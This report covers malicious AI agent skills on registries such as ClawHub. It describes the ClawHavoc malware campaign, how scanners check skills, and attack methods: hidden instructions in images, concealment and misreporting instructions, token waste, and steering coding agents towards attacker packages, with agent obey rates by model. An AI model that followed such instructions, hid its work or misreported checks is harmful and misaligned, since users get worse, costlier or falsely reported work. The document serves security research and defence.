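# Malicious agent skills that harm users without malware

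## What an agent skill is and how registries check it

An agent skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and other files, that an AI agent loads to do a particular kind of task. An AI agent is a program built around a language model. The model reads a request, chooses a step such as opening a file or running a command, checks the result, and continues until it determines that the task is finished. A skill supplies knowledge the model may lack, such as a company's format for expense reports or the right sequence of commands for editing a video. Public websites called registries list skills for installation, much as app stores list apps.

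Some people publish skills to harm whoever installs them. A malicious skill can install malware, but it can also do harm through its instructions alone. These can make the agent do worse work, favour someone else's product, use up computing that the user pays for, or give a false account of what it did. The publisher may also instruct the agent not to tell the user.

### The format and the loading sequence

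Much of the public evidence on malicious skills comes from OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, and from its registry, ClawHub. OpenClaw was called Clawdbot and Moltbot before its creator, Peter Steinberger, settled on its current name in early 2026.

Each skill centres on a text file, SKILL.md, which holds its name, description and instructions. Publishers may add helper scripts, reference documents or a list of the permissions the skill needs, but most do not, so the typical skill is a page or more of prose. Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, in *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), collected the latest version of 67,453 public skills from ClawHub on 31 May 2026. About 20% included files besides SKILL.md, and about 10% contained code files.

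Take an honest skill that turns meeting transcripts into minutes. An agent uses it in this order:

1. The user installs the skill, and its files go into a folder that the agent can read.
2. When a session starts, the agent sees the name and the description of each installed skill ("writes minutes from a transcript") and nothing more.
3. The user asks for minutes of Tuesday's meeting. The model judges that the description fits the request and loads the full SKILL.md into its context window, the stretch of text that a model can take into account at one time.
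4. The agent follows the instructions. If they call for a script, the agent runs it.

The user need not open SKILL.md at any stage. People usually choose a skill from its listing page, and the agent reads the rest.

The fourth step carries most of the risk, because the agent acts with the user's own privileges. OpenClaw can run shell commands (typed commands to the operating system), change files and send requests over the network. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) warns that unless the user confines OpenClaw, it can damage practically the whole system. The agent may also be logged in to the user's accounts. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill can act through those open sessions without exploiting a software flaw.

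This resembles an older problem called prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that a language model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the outside material as one run of text, with no reliable boundary between them. Developers can try to build an agent that treats a web page as information and ignores any instructions in it, but a skill is only useful if the agent follows its instructions. Koc and colleagues describe a skill as content that the agent "is expected to trust, follow, and reuse".

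### Tokens and what they cost

Language models process text in tokens, fragments that average around three-quarters of an English word. Companies that run models commonly charge by the token, and they charge more for output (everything the model writes, usually including intermediate reasoning the user may never see) than for input (everything it reads). Prices differ widely between models. A reseller of models hosted in Europe lists two prices per million tokens for each model on its page for a skill called *SkillScan*. In the customary order of input then output, they are $0.20 and $0.60 for the small model GLM 5.3 Flash, and $4 and $18 for the larger Kimi K3.

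An agent uses far more tokens than a chat does because it calls the model at every step and resends the conversation so far, including any skill it has loaded. If a 5,000-token SKILL.md stays loaded through a 40-step task, the user pays for 200,000 input tokens for that file alone, which cost 80 cents at the Kimi K3 price and 4 cents at the GLM price. Many providers discount text that repeats from one call to the next, so the real bill may be lower. A user on a monthly subscription pays nothing extra for each token, but heavy use uses up more of the plan's allowance.

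At the start of each session, an agent first reads only the short description of each installed skill, to save tokens. If it had fifty skills installed and read every SKILL.md, it would use many tokens on instructions it didn't need.

### A conventional malicious skill: ClawHavoc

In early February 2026 the security company Koi reported a campaign on ClawHub that it named ClawHavoc. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) describes the method, which was much the same across several hundred skills. Each skill posed as something useful, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a tool for summarising YouTube videos, and came with professional-looking documentation. A section headed "Prerequisites" listed another program that the user had to install first, and that program carried out the attack.

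VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many companies' antivirus products, analyzed one of these skills, called "Yahoo Finance", whose publisher had released more than 300 others. On Windows, the supposed prerequisite was a program to download in an archive from an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and then run. On a Mac, the instructions led to a script on another public site. Part of the script was encoded, which made its purpose hard to see at a glance. That part downloaded and ran a second file from a remote server. The file was a variant of Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords, browser cookies, stored credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. According to The Hacker News, criminals can rent Atomic Stealer for $500 to $1,000 a month.

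In these descriptions, the user pastes the command. Unit 42 describes early skills whose fake prerequisite directed the agent itself to decode and run the download, which removes even the brief human attention that pasting requires.

An attack like this leaves malware indicators, concrete traces that security tools can match. ClawHavoc and the skills that Koi found alongside it left several kinds:

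- Known files. VirusTotal published the hashes of the Windows program and of the Mac stealer. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Sixteen antivirus engines recognised the stealer.
- A hostile address. The skills relied on the same remote server, so one address linked listings that otherwise looked unrelated.
- A download-and-run command, with its target hidden by encoding.
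- A credential read. One skill outside the main campaign took the agent's own stored credentials and sent them to an outside address.

No antivirus engine flagged the "Yahoo Finance" skill package itself, because the archive held almost no code. As VirusTotal puts it, "The malware is the workflow." But the workflow required a download and a server, and an analyst who followed it found unmistakable malware. Once the analyst has recorded the address and the hashes, a program can search for them in every other skill.

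### Three ways of checking a skill

A signature-based scanner compares files with stored hashes, patterns and reputation lists. Hash matching is quick and very rarely wrong, but it finds only exact copies of known files, because changing one character changes the hash. Patterns can also detect variants of known malware, and reputation lists can detect addresses with a bad history.

An LLM-based scanner uses a large language model (LLM) to read a skill and judge what it would make an agent do. The model can assess ordinary prose, for which no signature exists, and can detect when a skill's contents do not fit its stated purpose. It can also mistakenly flag a harmless skill or pass a harmful one.

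The remaining method is to run the skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a tester gives an agent some tasks and records the files it opens, the commands it runs and the connections it makes. The tester observes the agent's behaviour instead of predicting it from the skill's text. Sandbox runs take more time and money than reading the text, and they cover only the tasks the tester thought to try.

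### What ClawHub has added, and when

ClawHub checked very little at first. Anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could upload a skill, The Hacker News reported at the time of the ClawHavoc findings.

In early February 2026 OpenClaw announced a partnership with VirusTotal that introduced both signature matching and a first form of LLM reading. Underhill (2026) had reported on it by 9 February in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*. ClawHub bundled each published skill into an archive, computed its hash and looked the hash up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal had no analysis on file, ClawHub uploaded the whole bundle, and a feature called Code Insight used Google's Gemini model to read it, starting from SKILL.md. ClawHub automatically approved skills judged benign, put warning labels on suspicious ones and immediately blocked downloads of malicious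 ones. It also rescanned all active skills daily in case a clean one turned bad. In the same announcement, OpenClaw wrote that harmful instructions in natural language would not trigger a virus signature and that a clean scan did not make a skill safe.

ClawHub introduced its own LLM-based scanner, ClawScan, in the same weeks. According to OpenClaw, it began as OpenAI's coding agent Codex with a prompt to look for the AI agent risks catalogued by OWASP, a software security foundation. The scanner was in use by 11 February 2026, when it rated a skill "benign", as ClawHub's *Skill Audit by Raini* (2026) shows. On 4 March, it rated a skill named Claw Secure Auditor suspicious because the skill's documentation didn't match its code. According to ClawHub's *Claw Secure Auditor* (2026), the documentation advertised VirusTotal and sandbox features and asked for an access key, but the code only searched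 local files for patterns and excluded itself from the search.

According to Unit 42, VirusTotal and ClawScan remained the main screens until the end of May 2026. On 1 June, OpenClaw announced that it would work with the chip company NVIDIA, whose scanner SkillSpector combines fixed checks with a review by a language model. SkillSpector searches for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and gaps between what a skill claims and what it does. Its findings do not block a skill by themselves. ClawScan began combining the results from SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawHub's own pattern search with the publisher's history to issue one verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. In Koc and colleagues' snapshot of 31 May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had produced 99.6% of these verdicts. The three sets of results seldom agreed.

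The June pipeline checks every new version of a skill before it appears in the catalogue, whereas under the February arrangement the VirusTotal scan ran after ClawHub had published the skill. Each published skill now also has a Skill Card, which records who published the skill, what it can do and what ClawScan found. ClawHub compiles the card itself rather than relying on the publisher's description.

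Between June and September 2026, ClawHub added another scanner, A.I.G, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab. A.I.G checks a skill's instructions for known vulnerability patterns and passes its findings to ClawScan, but cannot block a skill. In September, OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the documentation page on screening, still listed VirusTotal as part of an audit, though by then as "telemetry" that fed into ClawScan's review. A later version of the page names only SkillSpector, A.I.G and ClawScan's risk analysis. ClawHub may still use VirusTotal, but signature matching has clearly gone from a leading part of the process to a minor one.

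An audit now gives a skill a status (pass, review, warn or malicious) and a separate risk level, which indicates how much power the skill would have if the user ran it as intended. A skill that posts to social media may get a medium risk level even if nothing is wrong with it. ClawScan's main test is for coherence. It checks whether the skill's name, summary, permissions and contents fit together as a user would reasonably expect, and whether the publisher has disclosed the power the skill needs.

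Sandbox runs are the only one of the three methods that ClawHub does not appear to have adopted. A notice in ClawHub's *Claw-lint* (2026), an audit dated 1 May, states that ClawScan does not run the skill. The later documentation describes checks on the files a publisher submits but does not mention trial runs.

Where other platforms screen skills, the checks look similar. Skills.sh, another public registry, shows an outside company's audit results on its skill pages. One of these audits, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *edgeone-clawscan* (2026), lists the downloads, commands and data transfers found in one skill and rates it safe. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers a check to organisations on its Enterprise plans. When a member uploads or edits a third-party skill, Claude checks the contents for signs of malicious behaviour and returns a pass, a warning or a fail, usually within two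 minutes.

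## What counts as harm without a malware indicator

Security companies have established terms for what the ClawHavoc skills did, such as credential theft and malware delivery. They have no agreed term for a skill that leaves the machine and its passwords alone but makes the agent serve its user badly. The working term here is behavioural harm, and its definition does not come from any published source:

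A skill does behavioural harm when its undisclosed instructions leave the user worse off than an honest skill with the same declared function would, whether in quality, cost, impartiality or truthful reporting.

The user is the person who installs the skill. The declared function is what the name, description and listing page lead that person to expect. An instruction is undisclosed if the publisher does not mention it in any of those places and the declared function gives no reason to expect it. Mentioning it in SKILL.md is not enough, because the user does not have to open that file. A skill is honest if each of its instructions either is meant to serve the declared function or appears in the description, even if the skill is not a good one.

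A dishonest version of the previous section's skill for writing minutes from a transcript could make the agent leave out some decisions, which lowers quality, or reread the whole transcript after every paragraph, which raises the cost. It could slip one company's scheduling software into the action points, so the minutes are no longer impartial. It could also make the agent say it had checked every name against the attendance list when it had not.

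### Why the comparison is with an honest version

Comparing the agent's work with and without the skill would miss some harmful skills and flag some harmless ones, though it would be simpler.

Suppose an agent processes 60 of 100 invoices correctly without a skill and 90 with an honest invoice skill. With a dishonest version that makes it skip a step, the agent processes 80 correctly. The user chose the skill expecting it to be honest, so they have lost 10 correctly processed invoices, even though a comparison with having no skill would show a gain of 20.

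Comparing an agent's token use with and without a skill would wrongly make nearly all legitimate skills look wasteful, because every skill uses tokens once loaded, and a thorough one may use many. For some tasks, the comparison is impossible because the agent cannot do the work without the skill.

Sometimes an honest version of the skill already exists. *MMSkillRisk* (2026), a study of skills that combine text with images, assumes an attacker who either writes a malicious skill from scratch or tampers with a useful one. If the attacker tampered with a skill, the original is the honest version. The attacker in *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* (2026) also starts from harmless skills on public marketplaces. For a skill written from scratch, a tester has to either remove the suspect instructions or pick another skill with the same function. The size of the measured harm will depend on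 that choice.

### Five test cases

**A code-review skill with a disclosed triple cost.** The publisher of a code-review skill states on the listing page that the agent will read every file three times and that the bill will be about three times the usual one. This is not behavioural harm, because the user can weigh the price against the benefit before installing. It would be harm if the publisher had promised only a "thorough" review, because few people would infer a threefold bill from that word.

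**An incompetent skill that lowers accuracy.** A tax skill tells the agent to round every figure too early, so the totals come out wrong and the user is worse off. But anyone who installs a tax skill expects it to contain instructions on how to calculate, and it does, even though they are bad. Under the definition, the skill is therefore defective but does no behavioural harm. This is the definition's least comfortable result, because deliberate sabotage can look the same as incompetence in the text and in the error rate. Measuring accuracy would at least expose the poor work in both cases, and a registry could warn users without determining the cause.

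**A shopping skill that discloses its commission.** Whether this counts as harm depends on what the disclosure covers. If the publisher states that it earns a commission from certain shops and that the skill lists those shops first, the user knows what kind of advice to expect. If the publisher discloses the commission but not the instruction to list the paying shops first, the user knows that the publisher has an interest but still thinks the ranking is neutral. The second case is steering, meaning undisclosed instructions that make the agent's choices or advice serve a third party.

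Honest publishers have good reason to tell a skill to leave intermediate logs out of its answer, since most people want the result without forty lines of progress messages. An instruction counts as concealment here if it keeps from the user something relevant to their interests. Routine logs are not, but a log entry recording that half the input files failed to open is. An instruction to omit logs may therefore be harmless in a skill that reports failures elsewhere and harmful in one that does not.

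**A skill that skips checks and has the agent claim they were done** causes behavioural harm in two ways. Quality falls whenever an error gets through that the checks would have caught. Even if the work is right, the user has received a false account of it and will rely on it more than is justified. This is misreporting, a statement by the agent about its own work that the record of its actions contradicts. A tester can establish misreporting from a single run by looking for the checks in the record. To attribute it to the skill, the tester still needs a comparison, because agents can make such claims without being instructed to.

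### Whether malice requires intent

"Malicious" ordinarily implies that someone meant harm, but the definition leaves intent out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) require it in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. They studied 98,380 skills and counted a skill as malicious only if it showed at least one of six kinds of behaviour, such as credential theft or hidden functionality, and its implementation pointed to intentional abuse rather than an incidental bug. There is a good argument for requiring evidence of intent. A careless publisher is not an attacker, and a scanner that confuses the two will produce so many alarms that users stop reading them.

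*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) compared the declared capabilities of 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry with their actual capabilities, such as network access or running shell commands. It found at least one discrepancy in 80.0% of the skills, and attributed 81.1% of the discrepancies to developer oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. A scanner that treated every discrepancy as malice would flag four-fifths of those skills, mostly for developers' oversights.

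Neither a scanner nor a human reviewer can observe intent. Liu and colleagues inferred it from the skills themselves. Their malicious skills contained an average of 4.03 vulnerabilities each, spread over several phases of an attack, which is hard to explain as an accident. A skill that does behavioural harm gives a reviewer much less evidence of intent. It may consist of honest instructions and one extra sentence. If that sentence asks the agent to do the work twice, it could come from a conscientious publisher or from one who earns money on the tokens.

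A tester can find out whether a skill causes the user a loss by having an agent do the same tasks with and without the suspect instructions. Comparing the listing page with SKILL.md shows whether the publisher disclosed the loss. A user has reason to avoid a skill that causes an undisclosed loss, whatever the publisher intended.

Others have defined malicious skills by their effects too. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) defines a skill as malicious when its behaviour would harm the installing user, the user's environment or the agent's intended operation. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, defines a malicious skill by how the attack enters the skill, what it does, where the attacker places it and which observable effects confirm it. The formal definition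 does not mention intent, although two researchers judged whether each skill collected from public sources was genuinely malicious.

Because the definition ignores intent, a publisher who doubles users' bills by forgetting to remove a debugging instruction does behavioural harm. That is the right result when a registry is deciding whether to warn users, but it would be a poor ground for banning the publisher, a decision for which evidence of intent still matters. Concealment instructions supply some of that evidence, since a publisher who tells the agent not to mention the extra work presumably expected the user to object.

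### Skills that help a willing user harm others

Some skills do exactly what they advertise, but their advertised purpose is harmful. A skill for writing fraudulent messages does what its user wants and harms the people who receive them. In *HarmfulSkillBench*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues call these skills "harmful" and reserve "malicious" for skills that attack the person using them. In their terms, behavioural harm comes from malicious skills.

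Jiang and colleagues define a skill as harmful if its intended use violates established AI usage policies. They drew up 21 categories in two tiers, based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. Fourteen cover prohibited uses such as cyber attacks, fraud and weapons development. The other seven cover professional fields such as medicine, law and finance, where the policies allow AI assistance only if a human reviews the result and the user discloses that AI produced it.

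GPT-5.4-Mini then scored 98,440 skills from ClawHub and another registry, Skills.Rest, against these categories, based on each skill's name, description and section headings. By this measure, 4.93% of the skills were harmful (8.84% on ClawHub and 3.49% on Skills.Rest). Cyber attacks were the largest category, with 1,134 skills. The scoring was fairly rough. Two people labelled 500 skills by hand, and about a quarter of those that scored above the chosen threshold were not harmful.

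Jiang and colleagues tested six models with the benchmark's 200 harmful skills to find out whether a skill makes a model more willing to help with a harmful task. The average harm score was 0.27 when the tester made a harmful request directly without a skill, and 0.47 when the tester made the same kind of request with the relevant skill loaded. The score rose to 0.76 when the tester stated no harmful task and only asked the agent to read the skill and plan how to carry out its purpose.

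This problem differs from behavioural harm and needs different remedies. Disclosure resolves many cases of behavioural harm, because an informed user can decline the skill, but it doesn't protect the target of a fraud. A harmful skill can also have an accurate description, so a scanner that looks for gaps between a skill's description and its contents may find none.

The two groups overlap somewhat. Some harmful skills give financial or medical advice without the required safeguards, and the person harmed may well be the user. A fraud skill can also cheat the fraudster who installs it. Still, separating the groups makes a large difference to any count. Etteib and colleagues confirmed 131 malicious skills on three marketplaces. They treated offensive tools separately unless the tool attacked its own user or agent, and including the tools they set aside raises the total to 211.

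### Where existing classifications leave these harms

Guo and colleagues give the most detailed list of what malicious skills do. MalSkillBench contains 3,944 malicious skills, of which their own pipeline generated 3,214. They collected 703 more from public sources and took 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. They sort the behaviours into 15 categories:

| Code | Behaviour | What it covers |
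|---|---|---|
| B1 | Data exfiltration | Finding files or data and sending them to an outside address |
| B2 | Credential theft | Stealing passwords, access keys and other secrets |
| B3 | Remote code execution | Fetching code from elsewhere and running it once |
| B4 | Malware delivery | Fetching, installing and running a malicious program |
| B5 | Persistence | Writing to start-up or scheduling files so that the attack survives |
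| B6 | Reverse shell | Opening a connection through which the attacker can type commands |
| B7 | Ransomware | Encrypting the user's files and demanding money |
| B8 | Resource abuse | Cryptomining, denial-of-service attacks and fork bombs, which copy themselves until the machine stalls |
| B9 | Privilege escalation | Gaining more rights on the machine than the user granted |
| B10 | Role hijack | Replacing the agent's identity with another persona |
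| B11 | Safety bypass | Telling the agent to ignore its safety rules |
| B12 | Instruction override | Telling the agent to disregard earlier instructions |
| B13 | System prompt leak | Getting the agent to reveal its operator's standing instructions |
| B14 | Goal hijacking | Covertly redirecting the agent's task |
| B15 | Content manipulation | Putting biased or false content into the agent's output |

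An attacker can deliver B1 to B9 through code or text. B10 to B15 act on the agent's reasoning, so an attacker can deliver them only through text.

None of the 15 categories covers a skill that wastes tokens. "Resource abuse" sounds closest, but all its examples are attacks on computers, such as cryptomining and fork bombs. These consume the machine's processing power, so a program that monitors the processor can detect them. A skill that makes the agent reread its files uses up the user's money or subscription allowance while the machine runs normally.

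Steering fits well enough under content manipulation, or under goal hijacking if the agent ends up pursuing someone else's purpose. Misreporting is a form of false content, but the category does not distinguish an agent's false statements about the world from its false statements about its own work. A tester would check the two differently. Poor work fits badly because an agent that does the requested task with less care has not changed its goal, and its output may be incomplete without being false or biased.

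Guo and colleagues record how an attacker hides an instruction within a skill, for example in invisible characters or behind a skill whose entire purpose is a disguise. These methods hide the instruction from whoever inspects the skill. A concealment instruction can be plainly visible in SKILL.md, because it works against the user after the agent has loaded the skill.

The gaps follow from the categories' sources. Guo and colleagues took B1 to B9 from research on malicious software packages and B10 to B15 from research on prompt injection. They checked the list against samples of both and against the skills they had collected, and concluded that it missed no widespread behaviour. But known malware and injection attacks would include few examples of an agent doing slightly worse work.

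Their verification method also works best for conspicuous effects. They ran each generated skill in a sandbox and kept it only if the intended behaviour appeared. For attacks in code, the evidence was usually a file, process or network event. For attacks in text, they searched the agent's output for expected phrases and had a language model judge whether the behaviour had changed as intended. They did not run an honest version of each skill for comparison, so a modest loss of quality would have been hard to detect.

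In this check, 68.9% of the candidate skills for goal hijacking and 69.3% of those for content manipulation passed, compared with 94.5% of all attacks placed in code. A text-based skill also passed if the agent recognised the malicious instruction and refused it, so these figures are not rates of successful attack.

OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) is broader and less specific. The June draft, version 0.5, opens with "Malicious Skills" (AST01), defined as skills that appear legitimate but hide credential stealers, reverse shells, backdoors or social engineering instructions. It lists four behavioural indicators: unusual network connections, attempts to send files out, shell commands beyond the stated function, and changes to the files that hold the agent's memory or identity. A skill that produces false minutes every week could show none of these indicators.

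OWASP published version 1.0 of its Agentic Skills Top 10 on 17 August 2026. *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 explained*, by Adversa AI, a security company whose researchers helped review the list, summarises AST01 in that version as a deliberately hostile skill whose payload is either code or plain prose. That wording could cover deliberate behavioural harm. The summary gives ClawHavoc as its example.

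"Insecure Metadata" (AST04) covers false declarations, such as a skill that claims to use no network while its script connects to one, and it comes closest to the disclosure half of the definition. The remaining eight titles concern other matters:

- how a skill reaches the user: supply chain compromise, update drift and cross-platform reuse;
- what it can reach, and whose instructions it brings in: over-privileged skills, weak isolation and untrusted external instructions;
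- how organisations keep watch: poor scanning and no governance.

Token waste, steering and misreporting have no entry of their own.

Other classifications rest on the same assumptions. In four of the five attack categories in *MMSkillRisk*, the attacker means to leave the user's deliverable intact, whereas behavioural harm often consists of damage to the deliverable. *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* sorts attacks by the traditional security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its availability category includes hijacked processors and artificially long response times, which the paper treats as ways to degrade or disable a system. These are the closest match to wasted tokens in any of these lists.

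Liu and colleagues define "hidden functionality" as capabilities that a user could not infer from the skill's description, which is broad enough to cover many behavioural harms. But in their study, human reviewers saw a skill only if it had sent out planted credentials, made unexplained network connections, run disguised code or escalated its privileges. They would not have seen a skill that did harm only through the agent's ordinary work.

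People choose defences from a list of risks, so it matters how well the list fits. Mend.io's *The skill layer is a dependency problem without a lockfile* (2026) argues that nine of OWASP's ten risks are supply chain problems that the software industry has already solved for code packages, with measures such as signing each package and fixing its exact version. Mend.io sells tools for this kind of work. These measures protect users against impostors and tampered copies, but not against a harmful instruction that the publisher wrote, because the signature is genuine and the fixed version contains the instruction.

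## Instructions that worsen or steer the agent's output

Behavioural harm can lower the quality of the agent's output or steer it to favour a third party. Users may eventually notice bad work, such as a file with errors left in it. They have much less reason to question good work that has been steered, such as working code that depends on a package the skill's publisher wants to promote.

### Attacks on the user's files

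*MMSkillRisk* is fairly close to an experiment on damaged output. It took 28 legitimate skills that include teaching images, such as annotated screenshots, and hid unauthorised instructions in the images to make 36 compromised versions. It paired each version with three ordinary tasks, for a total of 108 cases, and ran every case with nine combinations of model and harness (the program that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent).

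Two of the five attack categories affect the user's files. In "artifact pollution" (21 cases), the agent finishes the requested work but also contaminates a file or workflow in a way the user did not ask for. In "integrity destruction" (24 cases), the attacker's goal is to disrupt the user's legitimate data or settings.

The paper reports results by category for only some of the combinations. GPT-5.6-sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, attempted artifact pollution in every case, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in 86% of cases. Agents resisted integrity destruction better. Kimi-K3 attempted it in seven of 24 cases (29%) in Codex and one of 24 (4%) in Anthropic's Claude Code.

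Across all five categories, the attack success rate was 43.1%, ranging from 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 81.5% for GPT-5.6-sol in Codex. The overall rate was 26.7% when the same instructions were written as plain text in SKILL.md. The lower rate is more relevant to most registry skills, which consist only of text.

For these rates, an attack counted as successful once the agent had submitted the unauthorised operation to a tool, even if the tool blocked it or the command failed. The figures therefore measure how often agents obeyed, and the number of damaged files could be lower.

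The researchers also compared task completion with the honest and compromised skills for five of the combinations, leaving out integrity destruction. The largest fall was from 92.9% to 89.3%, or three tasks out of 84, and one combination showed no fall. The user's task usually succeeded, as the attackers intended. In 36.5% of all runs, the agent both completed the task and submitted the attacker's operation, so a tester who checked only the finished work could have missed the attack. Five public scanners also missed most of the compromised packages, because they mainly read text and code and the instructions were in images. They flagged 2.8% to 11.1% of the compromised packages, slightly less than the 3.6% to 14.3% they flagged of the honest ones.

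An attack of this kind leaves an extra operation in the agent's record. But if a skill makes the agent check its work less carefully, the only trace is that the record contains fewer checks than it would with a benign skill. A tester has to measure the quality of the results to detect the drop in quality.

### Why one bad run proves little

An agent's results can vary between runs, even with the same skill and task. Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks with an honest skill and 80% with a dishonest version. If a tester runs each version once, there is an 18% chance that the honest version succeeds and the dishonest one fails (0.9 × 0.2), an 8% chance of the opposite, and a 74% chance that both succeed or both fail. If the tester instead ran the honest skill twice, there would be a 9% chance that the first run succeeds and the second fails.

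Ten runs of each version are still too few, because the dishonest version would match or outperform the honest one in about 38% of such tests.

To plan a proper test, the tester has to choose two error rates. A 5% significance level means that, if the versions are equally good, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that, if the drop from 90% to 80% is real, the test will detect it 80% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of runs needed in each arm (the runs with one version of the skill) is:

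n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² = 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 196

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary from run to run, and the last bracket is the size of the drop. A slightly more exact formula gives 199 runs per arm, so the tester needs about 400 in all.

The number of runs needed depends most on the size of the drop, because the formula divides by its square. Detecting a drop from 90% to 50% would take about 20 runs per arm, while detecting a drop from 90% to 85% would take nearly 700. A publisher who wants to stay unnoticed therefore has good reason to keep the drop small.

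At 400 runs per skill, testing all 67,453 skills in the May snapshot of ClawHub would take about 27 million runs. Using the same tasks in both arms can reduce that number, since some of the variation comes from differences in task difficulty. But the tester still needs a range of tasks, because 200 runs of one task measure the skill's effect only on that task.

Published benchmarks often have far fewer runs per comparison. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), which measures whether skills help agents, runs four tasks three times in each setting, so each agent has at most twelve runs per setting. That is enough to detect a collapse in performance but not a ten-point drop.

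### How often ordinary skills make the work worse

Worse output is weak evidence that a skill is malicious if ordinary skills often worsen output too. Several 2026 studies have tried to measure how ordinary skills affect output quality.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, office work and natural science. The benchmark's contributors selected skills for each task, and its maintainers reviewed them. Fixed automated tests determined whether the agent passed. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, with three runs per task in each condition, skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

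On 13 of the 87 tasks, however, the pass rate was lower with the skills than without them. The two largest falls were 7.4 points each. Each task was run 54 times with the skills and 54 times without them, so 7.4 points is a difference of four runs, which chance could easily produce. The benchmark is strong evidence that well-made skills help on average, but it does not establish that any particular one does harm.

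The average probably overstates how much the skills people find in registries help, because Li and colleagues used vetted skills and rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. People choosing from a public registry don't have the benefit of that selection.

Skills that the agents wrote for themselves did much worse. In a separate test with three combinations, agents first wrote skills for each task and then tried to solve it using only those skills. Their pass rates were 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points lower than with no skill. Each comparison used 261 runs per arm and all three showed a drop, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. The cause is less clear, because some agents never found the skills they had written, and writing them took effort away from the task. But some of the skills also contained errors, stated confidently, that the agents then followed.

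*SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) tests 98 public software engineering skills, each on a real code project, which is closer to what a registry user would encounter. The most helpful skill raised task success by 17.7 points, and the most harmful lowered it by 17.0. The harmful ones made the agent follow the skills' templates even where these conflicted with the user's explicit instructions. Each skill was tested on only about five tasks (490 in total), so the figure for any single skill is fairly uncertain.

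In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) investigated how such failures happen. They looked for tasks on which an agent failed with one skill but succeeded without it, or with another skill for the same purpose. They used tasks from both benchmarks, added similar skills from two public sites, and ran everything with Claude Opus 4.6. After removing weak and duplicate cases from 315 candidate failures, they attributed the remaining 125 to the skill.

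Only two of the 125 skills were plainly wrong for the task. In 46 cases, the skill led the agent to do a required part of the task incorrectly, and in 36 cases it led the agent to leave out a required part. In another 24 cases, the agent produced plausible work but put it in the wrong place. Most of the remaining cases involved software that failed or differed from what the task required.

One agent had to express a country's net exports as a percentage of its GDP. It divided the two figures but did not multiply by 100, so every value in the spreadsheet was a hundred times too small. In another case, the skill's example let users adjust several settings but not choose the model. The agent copied the example and omitted the model choice, although the task required it.

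These cases show how a relevant skill can cause bad work, but they don't show how often it does, because Dong and colleagues went looking for failures. They also compared only one run with the skill to one run without it. If an agent succeeds half the time regardless of the skill, it will fail with the skill and succeed without it in a quarter of all such pairs. The researchers reduced this problem by reading the records of both runs, which can show where the agent made an error by following the skill, but not that it would make the same error on the next run.

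None of these studies tests covert quality loss directly. *MMSkillRisk* tested unauthorised operations, and the others tested skills not designed to do harm. A direct test would compare an honest skill with a copy that makes the agent somewhat less careful, and have graders score the results without knowing which version produced them.

Evidence from ordinary skills suggests that a malicious publisher could deliberately worsen an agent's output. If an incomplete example can accidentally make an agent leave out a required setting, a publisher could presumably write such an example on purpose. It is unknown how much a publisher could worsen the output before users noticed.

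### Steering a coding agent towards a package

The evidence for steering is more direct. Programmers build on packages, bundles of ready-made code that anyone can publish on sites such as PyPI, the main one for Python. Coding agents now often choose these packages for them. Language models sometimes name packages that do not exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under one of those names and wait for someone to install it.

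In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could choose which package name the model produces, an attack they call Dependency Steering. The attacker adds a passage to a legitimate coding skill so that the agent prefers the attacker's package during ordinary work. The attacker does not change the model or the user's request.

The main experiment used coding prompts related to "requests", a popular Python package for fetching data from the web. The attacker's package had an invented name based on the real one. The researchers used 90% of the prompts to develop the added passage and kept 10% for testing. They measured the targeted hallucination rate, which is the share of test prompts for which the attacker's package appears in the code's imports, installation commands or list of dependencies.

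They compared three ways of producing the passage. The simplest was to recommend the package outright. The second was an automated search through a fixed set of wordings and placements. In their own method, one language model wrote candidate passages, another scored the results, and the system reused whatever worked. The first three columns below show the rates on requests that a language model wrote based on the most popular Python packages. The last column shows the rates for their own method on requests taken from the most popular questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask for help.

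| Model | Outright recommendation | Automated search | Researchers' method | Researchers' method, Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1% | 9.1% | 78.6% | 39.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11.7% | 10.4% | 35.1% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 66.7% | 76.7% | 89.7% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 61.3% | 61.3% | 93.6% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 87.5% | 93.8% | 100% | 62.1% |

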